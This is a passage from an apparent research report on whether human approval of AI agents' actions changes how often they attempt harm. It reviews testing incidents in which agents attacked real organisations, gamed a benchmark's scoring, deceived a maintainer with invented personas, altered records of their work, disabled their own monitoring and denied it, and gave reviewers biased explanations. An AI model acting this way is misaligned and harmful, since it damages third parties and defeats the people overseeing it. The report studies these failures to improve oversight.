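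The bottleneck explains at most part of the GitHub results, because most of the drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits, comes before anyone else reviews the code. AI may simply write longer code, or developers may throw much of it away. Pull requests rose almost as much as commits. The later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, could reflect slow review, but teams may also release on a fixed schedule or lack ideas worth releasing. Faster checking also wouldn't give an app more users. The elasticity of 0.25 can't show whether slow review is the cause, because Demirer and colleagues derived it from the same drop.

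Agents also do worse on real work than on benchmarks, whoever checks it. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, but METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in those from before 2022, and the second figure could be due to chance. Old code that is hard for an agent to understand would produce that difference, while slow review across the company would not by itself. Such code could also help explain why METR's developers lost time on established projects.

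In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam compared METR horizons that forecasters had estimated from other benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in converting between benchmarks could account for some of this gap, and the companies may define a task differently from METR. But slow reviewers would be hard-pressed to explain a gap that large, because a horizon depends on whether the agent succeeds, not on how soon someone approves the result.

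The evidence therefore best supports the review bottleneck as an explanation of what happens to code that already works, so autonomous scores shouldn't be discounted by a fixed amount to account for it. Removing the checks raises output most where agents are reliable, and elsewhere it may mainly let more bad code through. The share of changes that were undone stayed steady at He and colleagues' company, which suggests that quality didn't collapse there, but this measure misses hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

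### Supervised progress at an AI company

The most direct evidence on AI research comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent over eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

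This estimate covers people and agents working together, so it is closer to the danger described in Anthropic's policy than a time horizon is. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, but that doesn't make a research team eight times as productive. The estimate still depends on benchmarks, because METR judged progress mainly by how fast Anthropic's models' scores were rising. If those scores overstate how useful the models are, the estimate may overstate progress too.

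METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives little support to the idea that human checking will keep holding research back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. An AI company may be able to automate more of its checking than most businesses, since it can often test an idea by training a model and measuring the result. However, outsiders can't fully examine the case, because the assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

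Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have passed an earlier warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

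## Whether agents behave the same when a person approves their actions

A forecast that uses the attempt rate from an autonomous test assumes that the agent would try harmful actions just as often if a person were approving its work. No published experiment appears to have tested this by changing only whether someone approves the agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from tests in 2026 in which agents attacked real organisations, and from replays of those tests in which researchers gave the agents different information. The replays suggest that an agent's attempt rate can depend heavily on what people tell it, though some kinds of information make little difference.

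### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

None of the published accounts describes anyone approving the agents' actions as they worked.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks and had meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A flaw in the benchmark had made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Activity faded after many of the runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then.

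Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from hacking tests built by the same outside partner. They involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of work and no human messages along the way. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it later scanned its records.

UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. Some agents found and reused accounts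 that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and nine in 43 is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned actions.

| Incident | What the agent took its situation to be | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | A test whose scoring they could trick | Activity faded as runs ended |
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package to a public software repository | A simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real | Anthropic found it in a later scan |
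| Opus 4.7 attacks a company, copying user data and deleting records | A real company that the exercise allowed it to attack | Anthropic found it in a later scan |
| An internal Anthropic model breaks into outsiders' accounts | A replica of the whole internet | The model stopped when it realised the accounts were real |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Anthropic found it in a later scan |
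| Mythos 5 targets an open-source project in AISI's test | An exercise in which real people were "personas" | A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI halted the runs |

The second column is based mostly on the agents' written reasoning, which isn't always reliable. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

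In the most serious of AISI's cases, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team separately noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that the outcome was close in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

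The maintainer came closest to being an approver in these incidents, but was reviewing unsolicited code from a stranger. A user who has given an agent a task expects its requests to be routine, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved the dangerous ones. One maintainer's success is therefore poor evidence of which dangerous requests users would catch.

The incidents also don't show how often agents would attempt such actions during ordinary work, because in each one people had told the agents to hack something, and the Anthropic and AISI tests ran without the usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack.

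### Which information changed the attempt rate

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's most serious case. They restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with another model simulating the outside world so nothing real was at risk. They also edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test or that the agent was on the real internet.

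The additions didn't lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run reached a harmful action. When they stopped to ask Mythos 5 about the situation, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, once about four additions were included.

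They then added a section to the agent's own notes banning attacks. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The direct ban worked far better than evidence of harm, and an order from a user might have worked better still.

Anthropic ran similar replays of its own incidents. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

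These results give some reason to expect fewer harmful attempts from a supervised agent, because a supervisor can tell it which actions are forbidden. But the supervisor has to anticipate the harmful action or notice that the agent is moving toward it. The replays also suggest that explaining why an action would do harm may be less effective than forbidding it.

### How awareness of being tested distorts a forecast

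An agent that takes its targets to be simulated may attack them more readily than it would in real use, because it sees no victim, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the agent holds back because it suspects that the testers are checking its conduct.

AISI found signs of both in a larger set of 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it received were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% could be too high. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are safer or just better at recognising these tests.

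The problem has since grown. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test. The model may not have believed it was being tested, but even a suspicion could change what an agent does.

Suppose two models would each attack in 10% of runs when they didn't suspect a test, and never when they did. If the first suspected a test in 2% of runs and the second in 96%, the first would attack in 9.8% of runs and the second in 0.4%. The second would look about 25 times as safe, though both would be equally dangerous in real work that they didn't mistake for a test.

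Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but if it voiced suspicion in 96% of runs, that would leave about 12 out of 300. Even if none of the 12 contained an attack, the true attack rate could be as high as about 22%. A model may also have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of such reasoning in 0.76% of the traffic from its own staff's use of Codex. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

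Attempt rates also vary between tests of similar behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack. The tests differed in their tasks and in what they counted as harm, but in both, Mythos 5 acted harmfully far more often than its successors. The ranking was more consistent than the rates, but forecasting total harm requires the rates.

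Adding an approver could also affect whether an agent suspects it is being tested. Talking with a person who has a real project might make the agent less suspicious, but frequent approval requests might remind it that someone is watching. Nobody has measured either effect.

### When an agent asks, holds back or tries again

An agent working alone has few options when it can't properly complete its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks and nobody to report the problem to. A supervisor could have ended or corrected these tasks, which might have prevented some of the harmful attempts.

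Claude Code's pauses and the tests by Wu and colleagues showed that agents often ask when someone is there to answer. But an agent that decides when to ask has to notice a reason to ask. In AISI's replays, models that continued the attack mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. Opus 4.7 almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack the company it had found. An approval step that the software enforces doesn't depend on the agent noticing a problem, which is a reason to test it separately from whether the agent asks on its own.

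The reason an agent holds back also matters. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra didn't go through with an attack in AISI's scenarios, their main stated reason was that it would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. An agent that holds back because of practical obstacles might treat a reviewer's refusal as one more obstacle and look for another way to carry out the attack.

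Repeated attempts can get a harmful action past even a reviewer who catches most of them. If an agent tries three versions of the action and the reviewer has a 60% chance of stopping each one, at least one gets through 78% of the time. With a 90% catch rate, the figure is 27%. These figures assume that each decision is independent, but a reviewer who has just refused one request may read the next more carefully, or may give in. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that products let users rule out a whole approach, not just a single action.

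Refusals don't always lead to such attempts. When OpenAI's automated reviewer rejected Codex's actions, Codex found a safer method or asked a person.

Instructions from a person can also lead an agent to attempt more. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation. These cases are closer to ordinary supervised work than the hacking tests, because nobody had asked for an attack. If agents interpret instructions this broadly, they might also treat approval of one step as covering later steps that the person never considered.

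Users of other agents report overreach as well. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. Some agents exceeded the authority users had granted, took consequential actions without approval or misreported what they had done. These posts show that overreach still happens when people direct the work, but not how often, since people mostly post about experiences that stand out. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. If they are right, the failures that reviewers miss will tend to be the more severe ones.

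### When the agent makes its case to the reviewer

An approval step gives an agent a reason to describe its actions favourably. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 needed a person's consent to add its code to the project, and it tried to get that consent by deception. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had never instructed it to deceive anyone.

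Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a dishonest solution. They continued anyway and looked for ways to alter the record. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it examined. The prospect of review can therefore change how an agent presents a harmful action without making the action less likely.

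In one follow-up test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might have caused harm. The model admitted this more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. The test varied only who would see an explanation after the event, so it is indirect evidence about agents that need approval before they act. Still, it suggests that an agent may be less candid with a reviewer than its private reasoning would lead a tester to expect.

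A request can also mislead a reviewer when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, all of them sometimes gave invalid reasons for doubting it, and Mythos 5 did so most often. One common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep one. Every invalid reason they identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on. An agent's explanations may therefore be least reliable late in a long session, when a human reviewer is also likely to be tired.

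Biased explanations can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, caught the other incidents it tested but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Removing the explanations doesn't solve the whole problem, since the auto mode classifier, which doesn't receive them, would have blocked only two of the three main incidents.

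A fresh copy of the model might describe an action more accurately than the copy proposing it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the task history, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs that the system was real. A product could have such a copy write the description the approver reads, though nobody has tested whether this would help people catch more problems.

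### The missing experiment

Several studies come close to isolating the effect of an approver, but each changes something else. The replays changed what the agent knew and had nobody to approve its actions. The simulated user in the tests by Liu and colleagues also changed the agent's instructions. Anthropic's comparison of real coding sessions measured the harm that occurred rather than the number of attempts, and users chose their own mode.

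Researchers could adapt the replay method to fill this gap. They could restart the same runs many times and tell the agent in a random half of them that a person must approve certain actions. They would count harmful requests before they were approved or refused. If a program in a sealed environment then approved everything, any difference in the number of attempts would come from the agent's expectation of review. In a separate version, the approver could refuse some requests to test whether the agent gives up, asks for help or tries another route.

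The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference matters. If the agent attempts something harmful in 2% of unsupervised runs, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 runs per group. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a relative rise of just 16%, from 2% to about 2.3%, would cancel the benefit of having a reviewer. Detecting that rise would take about 32,000 runs per group. A program could run that many short tasks, but longer ones could be too expensive. The median successful Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and at that price the two groups would cost more than $10 million.
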